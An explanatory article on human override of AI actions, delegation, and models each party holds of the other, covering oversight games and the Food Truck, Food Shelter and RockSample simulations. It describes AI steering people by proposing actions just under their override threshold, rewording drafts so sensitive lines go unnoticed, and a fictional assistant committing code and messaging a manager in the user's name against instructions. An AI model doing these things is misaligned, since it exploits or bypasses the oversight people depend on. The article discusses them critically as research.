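# Human override and delegation when people and AI systems model each other

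## What override, delegation and models of the other mean

Human override occurs when a person stops or replaces an action that an AI system has proposed or begun. For example, a user may have time to stop an assistant program before it sends an email. Whether she does depends on the email and on what she thinks the assistant knows. If the assistant can predict her reaction, that prediction may also affect the email. Game theorists, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have each studied parts of this problem, often using different terms for the same thing.

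*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes such an assistant. The head of a research group lets an AI agent sort her mail, draft routine replies, schedule meetings and turn down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include collaborators, students and journalists, and some of her material is confidential. Suppose a journalist asks about a result the group has not published. The agent drafts a reply that describes the result and shows it to her for one minute before sending it.

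### The terms

She overrides the machine if she deletes the draft or sends her own version instead. The override cost is the effort, time or attention this takes her. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) apply this cost every time the person overrides the machine, and use it to represent her wish to have the machine do the work.

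Delegation happened earlier, when she handed her mail to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) has a fuller definition that also includes responsibility, accountability, clear boundaries and some way of establishing trust. Under either definition, delegation can come with or without the power to take the task back (her one-minute window).

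Deferral is the agent's choice to wait for a person's decision instead of acting. In a set of short stories about future office software in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024), a new assistant lets its user choose how often it will defer by asking whether it should act on his behalf, draft material for his review, or leave him in control of its actions.

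Oversight means watching what the agent does while being able to correct or stop it. The group head in Baum and colleagues' example cannot watch everything. They point out that reviewing each message would turn the arrangement back into a series of single approvals, and she would lose the time she hoped to save. So she has to guess which drafts to review, and she needs some model of the agent to do that.

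Trust is a user's belief that the agent will do the task well, and reliance is what she does with its output, whatever she believes. People often confuse the two. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) likewise distinguishes an attitude under uncertainty from a choice of behaviour, and adds that conversation records leave the user's private beliefs largely unobserved. Override logs have the same limit, since a user who distrusts the agent may still let a draft through because she is in a meeting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that even acceptance can mislead, because it may only reflect that the person would have made the same choice as the AI anyway.

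The agent has read a message from a co-author saying that the group may discuss the result early, but the group head has not. She remembers a phone call in which another co-author objected, and the agent has no record of it. Each has private information, which is something that one party has observed and the other has not. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this two-sided case formally by giving each player a private parameter. If the agent puts the chance that the result is still confidential at 2% and the group head puts it at 30%, the difference is a belief gap.

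Those are first-order beliefs, which are about the matter itself. A second-order belief is about what the other party believes, such as her guess that the agent thinks the result is public, or the agent's estimate that she thinks it is careless with secrets. A model of the other is one party's whole representation of what the other knows, wants and will do. For an AI, "belief" can simply mean a probability that its choices reflect.

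### Who models whom

As an invented example, if a leak would mean an hour of apologies for the group head and stopping the draft takes her three minutes, stopping saves her time on average whenever she puts the chance of a leak above 3/60, or 5%. Çelikok and colleagues derive a similar rule for one type of simulated person, who overrides the machine when she estimates that her preferred action is better than the machine's by more than the penalty for overriding. The rule doesn't specify how she forms that estimate.

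If neither party models the other, she judges the draft like any other text. Her 30% estimate is well above the 5% threshold, so she stops it. Her decision depends on her own evidence, the stakes and the downside of overriding. The co-author's message plays no part, because she never asks why the agent wrote what it did. The agent treats her interventions as fixed background noise, so it has learned nothing about her by the tenth override. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) point out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that an agent that treats another party this way cannot update its picture of that party over repeated encounters.

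Suppose instead that only she has a model of the agent. She knows that it reads all her mail, so the draft is evidence that something in the mail permits it. Say she thinks the agent would write such a draft in 90% of cases where the result is free to discuss and in 5% of cases where it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a leak drops from 30% to about 2%, and she lets the draft go. If she thinks the agent is careless and would write the draft in 30% of cases where the result is not free to discuss, the chance drops only to 12.5%, and she stops it. The draft, the stakes and the phone call are the same in both cases, so the override depends on her model of the agent. If that model is wrong, she will stop good drafts or pass bad ones.

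*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) covers the reverse case, where only the AI has a model of the person. The robot knows its own model and the human's, while the human knows only her own. The robot also has a description of what she can observe, and in the running example it shows her what a wagon contains, which she did not know, before she carries out her plan. If an email agent in that position forecast that the group head would stop the draft, it could attach the co-author's message, or it could reword the draft so that she misses the sensitive sentence. Either way she judges what the agent shows her, so whether she overrides it depends on its forecast as well as on her opinion. A week without overrides may mean that the agent is doing well, or that it has learned what she fails to notice.

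When each has a model of the other, she also has to consider why the agent did not ask. If she thinks it would have asked about any doubtful case, she takes its silence as reassurance and doesn't read the draft. Meanwhile, the agent may expect her to stop anything she dislikes, and so submit drafts it would otherwise have asked about. If each relies on the other in this way, neither checks the reply. The override then depends on second-order beliefs, and it can fail even though both parties are competent.

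*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this mutual dependence formally. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to oversee the action or let it pass, which the paper calls "trust" and this section calls reliance. A correction can happen only if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI acts without asking, the human cannot override it. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what would lead an agent to defer without outside enforcement. Their game extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of whether a machine will let a person shut it down.

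### Mutual theory of mind

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the capacity to work out what someone else thinks, wants or plans. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2022) introduced mutual theory of mind, a framework that applies this idea in both directions between people and AI systems. In this framework, each party forms perceptions of the other and gives feedback based on them, which changes the other's perceptions. These perceptions include "my understanding of your understanding of my mind".

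Wang and Goel describe the process in three stages. In the email case, the agent first uses the group head's past replies to infer what she wants. She then reads its draft and infers how the agent has understood her. Finally, she deletes the draft, with a note that nothing unpublished goes to journalists, and the agent revises its understanding of what she wants. Wang and Goel think it crucial that the AI also shows the user this revision. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether her correction changed anything beyond one email.

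Weisz and colleagues list what the mutual version adds to ordinary knowledge of the other's skills:

- The person understands what the AI knows about her. The group head realises, say, that the agent has noticed she rarely reads drafts after six.
- The AI represents the person's mental model of the AI. The agent estimates that she thinks it careless, and so mentions that it has checked.
- Each can update its model through interaction with the other.

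*Bridging the Gap*, by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, which requires that both models be explicit and that each party can see and change the other's. A group head who only guesses how the agent models her would not meet this definition; she would need to be able to open the agent's file on her and correct it. The paper also starts counting orders one step later, calling a model of the other's knowledge first-order and a model of the other's model of oneself second-order. The looser sense, in which each side holds a model of the other and updates it, is enough for explaining overrides.

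Having a good model of a person does not make an AI defer to them. In another of the stories by Weisz and colleagues, a programmer has told his assistant that he wants to review all its work before using it. On the day the code is due, he is late getting back from the doctor. The assistant correctly predicts how he would have finished the code, commits it and tells his manager, in his name, that it is done. The story is fiction and not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates the easily missed difference between predicting a person's decision and leaving the decision to them.

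Researchers also disagree about the vocabulary. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) accepts the two-way framework but holds that the two representations serve different functions, because the AI's is a statistical model that predicts behaviour, without assuming that the AI understands mental states. On this view, collaboration needs systems that support mutual adaptation, and pretending that the AI has a theory of mind may even hinder collaboration. This dispute does not affect the four situations, because predicting her override is enough to change what the agent does.

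### The formal tools

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It consists of a set of states (such as "the draft is waiting" and "the draft has gone out"), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state and action. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

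In an MDP the decision maker sees the state, but the email agent cannot tell for certain from the mailbox whether the result is confidential. This is called partial observability, and a model that includes it is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The decision maker receives unreliable observations and keeps a belief, which here means a probability distribution over states, such as 30% confidential and 70% free.

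Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Finding the prize scores 10, finding the tiger scores −100, and listening for a growl scores −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door beats listening only if the player is more than 90% sure the prize is behind it, because at 90% the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl takes an undecided player from 50% to 85% sure, which is not enough, but a second growl from the same side takes her to about 97%. An AI that can ask its user a question faces the same kind of choice. It can accept the small, certain loss of asking or gamble on what it already believes.

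A best response is the action that works best if the other party does what one expects, so it can be a very bad move when that expectation is mistaken.

Common payoff is the assumption that the person and the AI score every outcome the same way, so that they differ only in what they know or believe. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make this assumption in studying assistance games, in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows which goal earns it. Baum and colleagues observe that the economic theory of delegation starts from an agent with its own interests. For AI, they replace those interests with the possibility that the system has inherited or developed dispositions that conflict with what its user specified. Common payoff is a strong assumption because it excludes this possibility.

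### Cutting the regress short

Choosing a best response is harder when both sides are doing it. What the group head should do depends on what the agent will do, which depends on what it expects her to do, which depends on what it thinks she expects of it. Each further layer can change which action is best, and the problem has no natural last layer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that agents with endlessly nested beliefs correspond to functions that no computer can compute. The difficulty is self-reference, since a perfect reasoner would have to model the other party's model of that same reasoner. They compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the halting problem (no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop).

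Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's own framework is the interactive POMDP, which extends an ordinary POMDP by giving an agent beliefs about the other party's model as well as the state of the world. To keep this finite, they define beliefs in levels, up to a chosen limit. A level-0 belief covers only the world and treats the other party as noise. A level-1 belief covers the world and the other's level-0 models, level 2 is defined over level 1, and so on. With M candidate models at each level, l levels require solving on the order of M to the power l ordinary POMDPs, so ten candidates and three levels mean about a thousand. A reasoner at any fixed level may also fail to predict someone more sophisticated. Çelikok and colleagues avoid the recursion by analysing each party in isolation and assuming that it already has a sufficiently useful model of the other.

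This kind of hierarchy is generally called level-k reasoning. A player at level k assumes that the other player reasons at a lower level. Definitions of the lowest level differ. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the level-0 agent believes that the other party acts at random. Lazarski and Fisac start with a human, H0, who pursues her goal as if the robot were not there. R1 is a robot that assumes the human is H0 and infers her goal from her moves. H2 is a human who anticipates R1's inference and chooses her moves accordingly, and R3 is a robot that expects the human to act like H2.

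Their example is a building task. Two blocks are stacked, and the human wants one of two shapes, called A and B here. The only good next move towards A is a block at the side. B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A and places a block at the side. R1 assumes that someone who wants A always does this and someone who wants B does it half the time. If R1 began with a 25% belief in A, it now has 40%, so it puts the next block on top and completes B. If she had placed her block on top, R1 would have been certain of B, so she has no move that prevents the wrong structure, however rational R1 assumes her to be. R3 instead assumes that a human who wanted B would anticipate R1's inference and put her block on top, which leaves no doubt, so it takes a block at the side as evidence for A.

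Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for the class of games they study, the ladder can stop at R3 without loss. The proof doesn't cover other games, and other researchers have objected that this way of reading people is fragile. If a human wants B but happens to place the side block first, without meaning to signal anything, she will get A. Lazarski and Fisac answer that, whether or not R3 is right about her, it responds more to what she does than R1 would, which gives her more control over the outcome.

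## How an AI behaves when it can predict a person's override

In the block-building game, the person and the robot clashed because only she knew what she was building. A person and an AI can also clash when they share a goal but disagree about how the world works. Suppose the driver of a self-driving car can take the wheel at any time. She and the car have the same goal, a quick and safe trip, but she thinks accidents in the fast lane are 25 times more likely than they are. When the car moves into the fast lane, she takes over.

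*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) calls this the helper-AI problem. The person and the AI receive the same reward, so the common-payoff assumption holds, and both can see the current state. But each has its own probabilities for what will happen next. The AI has the correct probabilities and also knows the person's.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that one can convert any two-player game with different rewards into a game with a shared reward and different beliefs. Mathematically, an AI that shares a person's goals but disagrees about the facts can therefore be as hard to work with as an AI with other goals.

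### Intervention games

Overrides can be studied with an intervention game, in which the person either replaces the AI's action with their own or takes a null action that lets the AI's choice stand. Each override reduces the reward that the person and the AI share. Without this penalty, a person in a self-driving car, for example, might always prefer to drive.

Some invented numbers illustrate what the AI gains by predicting her. Suppose the trip is really worth 10 in the fast lane, 8 in the middle lane and 5 in the slow lane. Because she overestimates the risk, she values them at 2, 4.9 and 5. Taking the wheel lowers the score by 0.15. A naive AI, which assumes that she shares its beliefs, picks the fast lane. She takes over and moves to the slow lane, and they score 5 − 0.15 = 4.85, less than the 5 she would have scored by driving from the start. An AI that knows her beliefs picks the middle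 lane. She values the slow lane only 0.1 more, which is less than the 0.15 she would lose by taking over, so she lets the AI drive and they score 8.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same ordering in two simulated tasks of 100 steps each. One was driving on a multilane highway, where the driver overestimated the accident risk. In the other, the pair gathered food that appeared at random on a five-by-five grid while keeping a shelter from collapsing, and the person overestimated how often a move would go wrong. In both tasks, an AI that knew the person's beliefs did considerably better than a naive AI and better than the person's own policy. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did worse than leaving every decision to the person, because she used overrides to impose her own policy anyway and each one incurred the penalty.

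As the penalty for overriding the AI increased, the person intervened less, which brought the shared system's scores closer to the best possible one. Higher penalties helped because the experimenters had made the AI right and the person wrong, so this result doesn't show that they help in general.

One NIPS referee of *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) called its experiments "cursory", and another asked for tests with real-world data and settings.

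### What the AI gains by committing itself

The AI in this model fixes its policy for the whole task at the start. The person sees the policy and chooses the best response to it according to her own beliefs. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Few drivers could read a car's entire policy or compute a best response to it, but Dimitrakakis and colleagues intend the assumption to represent a driver who has already got used to how the car behaves.

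The AI can also get her to accept its present step by committing to what it will do later, because whether she overrides now depends partly on what she expects it to do then. This dependence makes the AI's best policy NP-hard to find, which means that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. That policy may depend on how the pair reached a state as well as on the state itself.

Their algorithm approximates the answer by working backwards from the last step. At each step, for every response the person might make, it looks for the highest-scoring mixture of AI actions that would lead her to judge that response best, then keeps the best of these results. Mixtures matter because an AI that chooses at random between two actions can sometimes keep her from intervening where either action alone would not. In the simulations, mixtures did slightly better than fixed choices.

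In this setting, knowing her beliefs can't hurt the AI, since it could always ignore them and play the naive policy. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a condition under which it strictly gains. Suppose the AI would do better with some other policy if she kept playing her best response to the naive one. She prefers that response to the next-best one by some margin, so the AI can mix in a little of the other policy without changing her response. It can mix in more if she underestimates how much its actions matter.

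They also bound what the naive AI can lose, but the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, no policy can score more than 20 in total. The bound on the loss is 800 times the largest difference between the two sets of probabilities. If one party puts the chance of an accident at 1% and the other at 2.5%, that difference is 0.03, because the differences of 0.015 for "accident" and 0.015 for "no accident" are added together. The bound is then 24, which is more than the AI could possibly lose. One referee similarly complained that it was hard to tell whether the bounds were non-trivial.

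The claim that knowledge can't hurt also assumes that the AI commits once, for the whole task. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies leader-follower games in which the leader receives new information about the follower partway through and both then replan. It proves that a leader who starts with a wrong model of the follower can do better overall than one who starts with the correct model. In the paper's simulations of collision avoidance, this happened often enough to matter. The followers are mathematical models, so the result is a reason for caution about the theory rather than evidence of how people behave.

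A rough model of the person may be enough. In a related working paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) report experiments in which the AI was a useful helper even though its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate.

### Propose, allow or override

Çelikok and colleagues drop two of these assumptions. Their AI doesn't know what the person believes or how much she minds intervening, and has to learn both. She sees only the action it proposes, not its whole policy. The researchers think this is more realistic, and point out that it may not be possible to make a human play the follower.

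They call the pair a centaur, a decision maker that is part human and part AI and looks like one agent from the outside. Each round goes as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action, using its current model of the person to predict her answer.
2. She sees the proposal. If she does nothing, it goes ahead.
3. If she overrides it, her own action goes ahead instead and she pays the override cost. The AI may also receive a penalty or a reward, which its designer has set.
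4. Both see which action took place, and the AI updates its model of her.

Each party has its own version of the task, which can be wrong. The versions may differ about how likely events are, as in the helper-AI problem, but they can also differ about how much a delay matters. (They can differ about what the evidence shows too, which causes a separate problem that the next section takes up.)

### The override rule

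To predict an override, the AI needs to know how the person decides. Suppose she believes *b* about the current state. Let *V(b)* be the value she expects if she does what she thinks best now and at every later step. Let *Q(b, a)* be the value she expects if action *a* happens now and every later action is the one she thinks best. The AI has proposed *a*, and overriding it reduces the value she receives by *c*.

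If she lets the proposal through, she expects *Q(b, a)*. If she overrides it, the best she can do is her own favourite action, which gives her *V(b)* minus the cost. So she overrides when *V(b) − c > Q(b, a)*, or equivalently when

*V(b) − Q(b, a) > c*.

The left side is how much better she thinks her best action is than the AI's. In the lane example, it was 5 − 4.9 = 0.1 for the middle lane, which is less than 0.15, and 3 for the fast lane.

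The derivation depends on the assumption, built into both *V* and *Q*, that everything will go as she would choose from the next step on, with no further overrides. This is correct only if the AI starts agreeing with her at that point. Çelikok and colleagues call someone who expects this a machine-optimistic human. They argue that nobody has a perfect model of a machine, and that optimism is one of the most common shortcuts people take when they can't work everything out. They present machine optimism as one of many possible models of a person.

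The research-group head in the email example changed her opinion of the agent according to how careless she thought it was. A machine-optimistic person doesn't do this, and even after her tenth override she expects the AI to agree with her from the next step on. She also never treats a proposal as a sign that the AI may know something she doesn't, because she judges the proposal using only her own picture of the task.

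An AI can therefore get a series of small deviations past her when she would have stopped one large one. The numbers in this example are invented, but the result follows from the rule. Suppose that the override cost is 0.2 and the AI proposes five actions in a row, each of which she estimates to be 0.15 worse than her own choice. Each gap is below 0.2, so she allows all five. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the losses add up to 0.75, nearly four times the override cost, and she would have stopped a single proposal with a gap that large.

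Allowing all five deviations is better than overriding all five, which would cost her 5 × 0.2 = 1 rather than 0.75. Her mistake is overlooking the effect of one early override. An AI that knows her values and sees her override a gap of 0.15 will conclude that her override cost is below 0.15 and stop proposing deviations of that size. She would have borne the cost of 0.2 once and avoided the later deviations. But the machine-optimistic person sees no reason to do this, since she expects no more disagreements.

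### How the AI learns her limits

The rule gives the AI a simple way to learn about a person. It starts with a list of possible people, each with an override cost and a way of seeing the task, and after each round it drops those who would have acted differently. Suppose the AI already knows the person's values and is considering override costs from 0 to 0.5. If she lets through a proposal with a gap of 0.1, her override cost must be at least 0.1. If she then overrides one with a gap of 0.3, it must be below 0.3. The AI learns both when she overrides and when she doesn't, but only about cases near the ones it has tried.

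In practice, the AI doesn't know the person's values or how hard it is for her to override, so one override can have several explanations. She may think the action is terrible, or she may think it is only slightly worse than the alternative and find overriding easy. The AI has to consider both possibilities until it can tell them apart from what she does in a later round.

Çelikok and colleagues tested this in two simulations in which every person is a computer program that follows the override rule exactly. The people in the helper-AI experiments are also programs, which compute a best response. The title of Aalto University's press release about the centaur paper, *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties leading to better decisions*, could suggest that the experiments involved real people. The simulations show what follows if people behave like the model, but they can't show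 that people behave that way.

### Food Truck: the same AI with three override costs

In the first simulation, a person asks an AI to drive her to the nearest vegan restaurant. She likes vegan food best, then doughnuts, then noodles. The shortest route goes past a doughnut shop. She expects to resist the doughnuts, but gives in when she gets close and regrets it afterwards.

Her weakness comes from how she discounts delayed rewards. She divides the value of a reward that is *t* steps away by 1 + γ*t*, where a larger γ means more impatience. (This γ is not the discount factor from earlier.) The main example uses γ = 7.5. In an invented illustration with the same γ, a doughnut is worth 10 and a vegan meal that comes three steps later is worth 20. When the doughnut is ten steps away, she values it at 10/76, or about 0.13, and the meal at 20/98.5, or about 0.20, so she plans to have the meal.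 At the shop door, she values the doughnut at 10 and the meal at 20/23.5, or about 0.85, so she prefers the doughnut. The AI uses ordinary discounting, which takes 5% off for each step of delay, so it ranks the meal higher from any distance.

The AI knows neither her impatience nor her override cost. Çelikok and colleagues gave it 2,000 candidate people, covering 400 levels of impatience and five override costs. For an impatient person, the route it ended up with depended on the cost:

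| Override cost | What the person does | Route the AI learns to take |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.2 | Overrides whenever she disagrees | To the doughnut shop |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | Stops the short route, but lets a detour pass | A detour around the doughnut shop to the vegan restaurant |
| 0.4 or more | Lets the short route pass | The shortest way to the vegan restaurant |

In the middle case, the AI first tries the shortest route, and the person takes over to get a doughnut. On later trips, the AI turns off earlier and stays away from the shop. The detour takes two extra steps, but she doesn't think saving them is worth an override. She ends up much better off by the experimenters' standard, which adds up her rewards without discounting them for delay.

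The AI is equally capable in all three rows, so the person's reluctance to intervene determines how much the AI can help. When the penalty for intervening is 0.21, she gets her vegan meal. When it is 0.2, the AI itself learns to drive her to the doughnut shop. When she is patient enough to agree with the AI, it takes the shortest route and she never intervenes.

This makes it hard to decide how easy overriding should be. Making the wheel easier to grab gives the driver more control, but she may lose the help she asked for. If the wheel is harder to grab, she will tolerate more of the AI's actions, whether or not they are right.

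### Food Shelter: who is teaching whom

The second simulation is a version of the food-and-shelter task. A piece of food is worth 1, and each step with a collapsed shelter loses 0.1. Any move has a 10% chance of going wrong and landing the pair on a neighbouring square, but the person thinks straight moves go wrong 55% of the time and diagonal moves always do. Her override cost is only 0.05.

This time the AI had 1,200 candidates, and it worked out the person's view of the task and her override cost after about ten of the 100 steps. It consistently scored higher than both the person acting alone and an AI that ignored her and proposed whatever it thought best. It did better because it found states in which she would not override a diagonal move.

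Ten steps is fast, but the experiment made the inference easy because the person never made a slip, and her real pessimism and override cost were both within the ranges the AI considered. Çelikok and colleagues claim only that the AI can infer a useful model of a person when it starts with a good set of candidates. A real user who overrides because she is bored or has misread the screen may not match any of those candidates.

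Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the beliefs, so that the person was right and the AI was the pessimist. The AI that ignored her did very badly, because she kept overriding it and its designer had set a penalty of 0.2 for each override. The AI that learned about her soon performed about as well as she did. They say the person taught the AI a better policy through her overrides.

Correct behavior after a mistake doesn't show that a person has taught the AI why it was wrong. Another AI in the same study knew the person's view from the start but misunderstood the task. It also matched her performance, simply by avoiding proposals she would block. If she stopped watching, nothing in its understanding of the task would keep it from going back to its old policy.

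The same process can also spread the person's mistakes. The AI that learned to drive to the doughnut shop and the AI in the swapped experiment both found a policy that she wouldn't override. She was right in the swapped experiment and tempted in the doughnut case, but the AI can't distinguish the two from her overrides alone.

In one more case, the person and the AI both had the correct beliefs. An AI that ignored the person still did worse than she did, because it planned by sampling possible futures and sometimes chose badly, so her overrides were useful even when the two didn't disagree about the task.

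### The price of an override to the AI

Designers decide how much to penalize or reward the AI when a person overrides it. Çelikok and colleagues suggest a penalty for a self-driving car, because it should avoid forcing its driver to take control. For autonomous flight, they suggest a reward might be better, so that the system safely triggers an override when the operator is losing attention.

Under this protocol, if the person blocks a proposal, her own favourite action goes ahead. The AI could have got the same result by proposing that action itself. So with any penalty above zero, it has no reason to propose something it knows she will block, unless the override would teach it something.

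When the AI isn't sure whether she will override it, the size of the penalty affects which actions it should try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it estimates an action would be 0.3 better than her favourite. With a penalty of 0.2, it should try the action if the chance that she will allow it is above 40%, since 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.2. With a penalty of 2, the chance has to be above about 87%. An AI with a very high penalty will mostly propose what she would have done anyway, so it will rarely annoy her, but it will also help her very little and learn little about what she would have accepted. Agents that learn by trial and error can find other ways to avoid overrides, which a later section covers.

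A negative override penalty rewards the AI for provoking the operator into overriding it. If each override earns the AI 0.5, it should propose something she will block, even when it knows she would accept an action worth an extra 0.3. With a flat reward, it would do this constantly. The flight example therefore needs a reward that applies only when the operator's attention is slipping, which the model allows because the reward can depend on the state. Even then, the AI would be trying to regain an inattentive operator's attention by proposing something she should reject, and she may not notice. The experiments do not test this idea, because the simulated people always look at every proposal and the penalties were never negative.

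### Does this steer people past their own judgment?

An AI that knows exactly how much a person will tolerate can choose actions just inside that limit. One can object that the person is still free to override the AI but no longer really decides. The AI can make a diagonal move without persuading her that it is safe, by finding a moment when stopping it isn't worth her effort. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe their own AI as steering the other agent, and Çelikok and colleagues use the term "nudging".

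Çelikok and colleagues reply that their AI never removes an option. The person can override any of its actions, or even all of them. They contrast this with earlier proposals in behavioural economics that protect people from temptation by taking options away, an approach they consider unsuitable for an AI. They add that the override cost comes from the person's own incentives, so if she lets a detour pass because grabbing the wheel isn't worth it, that is also her choice.

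The reply works best for Food Truck, where the person asked for a vegan restaurant and still prefers the vegan meal when the car turns off early. The AI is holding her to her own plan. Oliehoek (2022, *AAMAS'22 paper*) describes this as helping the human pursue "its true goals". But the experimenters decided which goals were the true ones when they chose to score her without discounting. This AI could not distinguish a person who changed her mind about lunch for a good reason from one who gave in to temptation.

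It works less well for Food Shelter, where the person has no earlier plan for the AI to protect. She believes that diagonal moves always fail, and the AI makes them anyway whenever she won't bother to stop it. She benefits because the experimenters have arranged for the AI to be right. But Çelikok and colleagues say that even a machine's designer generally doesn't know the correct model of the task. If the AI were wrong, it could use the same knowledge of her limits to make mistakes that she wouldn't stop.

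In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini (2023) accepts that nudges can improve people's behaviour but stresses that they must be used responsibly and ethically. Keeping every option open meets at most part of that requirement, because the penalty for using an option also has to be small enough that people can use it. Over a 100-step run of Food Shelter, someone who overrides every action at a penalty of 0.05 each loses 5 in total, equal to the value of five pieces of food.

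The protocol does guarantee that, at each step, the AI can't get an action past her that she considers worse than her own choice by more than the override cost. This limit protects her well when overriding is easy. Çelikok and colleagues associate a very high override cost with over-reliance on the AI. A person with such a high cost has the least protection, because her limit for each step is high and, as in the example of the five deviations, the rule doesn't require her to keep a running total.

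## What an override tells an AI when the two believe different things

A person may stop an AI because she wants something different, or because she wants the same thing but believes the facts are different. The driver's impatience caused the disagreement in Food Truck, and the person's mistaken beliefs caused it in Food Shelter.

Çelikok and colleagues let the AI consider only one of these explanations in each simulation, so it never had to work out whether an override came from the person's wishes or her beliefs. With a real user, the AI would have to work this out, and it couldn't do so from a single override.

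### A rover and a disputed sensor

Çelikok and colleagues illustrate the problem with RockSample, a test problem in which a rover gains reward for collecting good rocks and loses reward for collecting bad ones. The rover knows where the rocks are but has to measure them to find out which are good. It can measure a rock from anywhere on the map, but the readings get noisier with distance. A reading taken on top of the rock is perfect.

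The person and the AI both want good rocks, but they disagree about how well the sensor works at long range. The AI correctly believes it works well, so it wants to measure every rock from the starting corner and then collect the good ones. The person thinks long-range readings are nearly worthless, so she wants the rover to drive to each rock and measure it there. Her plan wastes time because the rocks are far apart, but she overrides the AI whenever it tries its own plan.

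Unlike the pair in Food Shelter, the person and the AI here disagree about the present state, even though they have seen the same readings and neither has private information. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem. It can also arise when both hold the same beliefs about the sensor but track the evidence differently, for instance because one forgets old readings.

Some invented numbers show how large the disagreement can get. Suppose the rover has to commit to a rock from a distance. Committing to a good rock gains 1 and committing to a bad one loses 9, so committing beats leaving the rock alone only if the rock is more than 90% likely to be good. The AI and the person both start out 50% sure that it is good. The AI thinks the sensor is right 95% of the time at this range, and the person thinks it is right 55% of the time. After one "good" reading, the AI is 95% sure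 that the rock is good and proposes to commit. The person is only 55% sure and overrides the AI.

More readings would eventually convince her. In her view, each "good" reading multiplies the odds that the rock is good by only 55/45, or about 1.22, and each "bad" one divides them by the same amount. To pass 90% she needs 11 more good readings than bad ones. If the rock is good and the sensor really is 95% accurate, that takes about 12 readings on average for that one rock. A penalty for overriding the AI reduces the number slightly. If stopping the AI loses her 0.5, she will let it commit once she is 85% sure, which takes 9 more good readings than bad ones.

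In Food Truck, the AI found a detour that the driver would tolerate. The equivalent here would be to drive part of the way to a rock and measure it from closer up. Çelikok and colleagues point out that this may not work, because the human still considers any reading very noisy unless the rover took it on top of the rock. The AI can measure the same rock repeatedly, but that may take longer than driving to all the rocks.

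### The wrong lesson

Suppose the AI doesn't know how accurate she thinks the sensor is. It has seen her override a commitment after one good reading, and at least two explanations fit. She may think the sensor is 55% accurate, or she may trust it as much as the AI does but mind bad rocks more than the AI assumed. If a bad rock loses her 20 instead of 9, she needs to be over 95.2% sure, so 95% isn't enough.

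An AI that picks the second explanation when the first is true will seem to have learned something, because it will correctly expect her to override the same proposal next time. The mistake shows when the situation changes. If engineers install a new sensor that she and the AI both consider 93% accurate, she will be happy to commit after one good reading. But the AI wrongly believes she wants to be over 95% sure, so it leaves the rock behind.

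The opposite mistake may be worse. If she doesn't want the rock, perhaps because she is saving it for a later mission, an AI that attributes her decision to her opinion of the sensor will keep collecting readings to convince her, because it treats the decision as an error that enough evidence will correct.

The AI can tell some of these explanations apart by choosing its next proposal carefully. After a second good reading, someone who trusts the sensor but dreads bad rocks would be 99.7% sure and would accept, while someone who distrusts the sensor would be only 60% sure and would override again. A good reading taken on top of the rock, where the sensor is perfect, would convince both of them. If she still says no after that, neither the sensor nor the risk explains her override, and the AI should conclude that she wants something else.

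This works only if the AI can find evidence that both it and the human accept. Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved that a difference in rewards can be rewritten as a difference in beliefs, which suggests that overrides in one unchanging task may never be enough to tell which kind of difference caused them.

### What brings two beliefs together

Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two beliefs can be after one more step. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible state, one takes the logarithm of the AI's probability divided by the person's, weights it by the AI's probability, and adds up the results. The gap is zero when the two agree completely. If *G* is the gap now, then the expected gap after one action and one observation is at most

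*(1 − α)G + 3v√ε − (vG / (√2 log(1/μ)))²*.

The first term is about how the world changes. Its mixing rate *α* is higher when the next state depends less on the present one. If a storm reshuffles all the rocks, what either party believed about them before matters less, so part of their disagreement disappears. With *α* at 0.3, at least 30% of the gap between their beliefs closes. In RockSample *α* is zero, because driving around doesn't change which rocks are good. Çelikok and colleagues also prove that an action leaves the gap unchanged if its outcome is certain and it never turns two different states into the same one.

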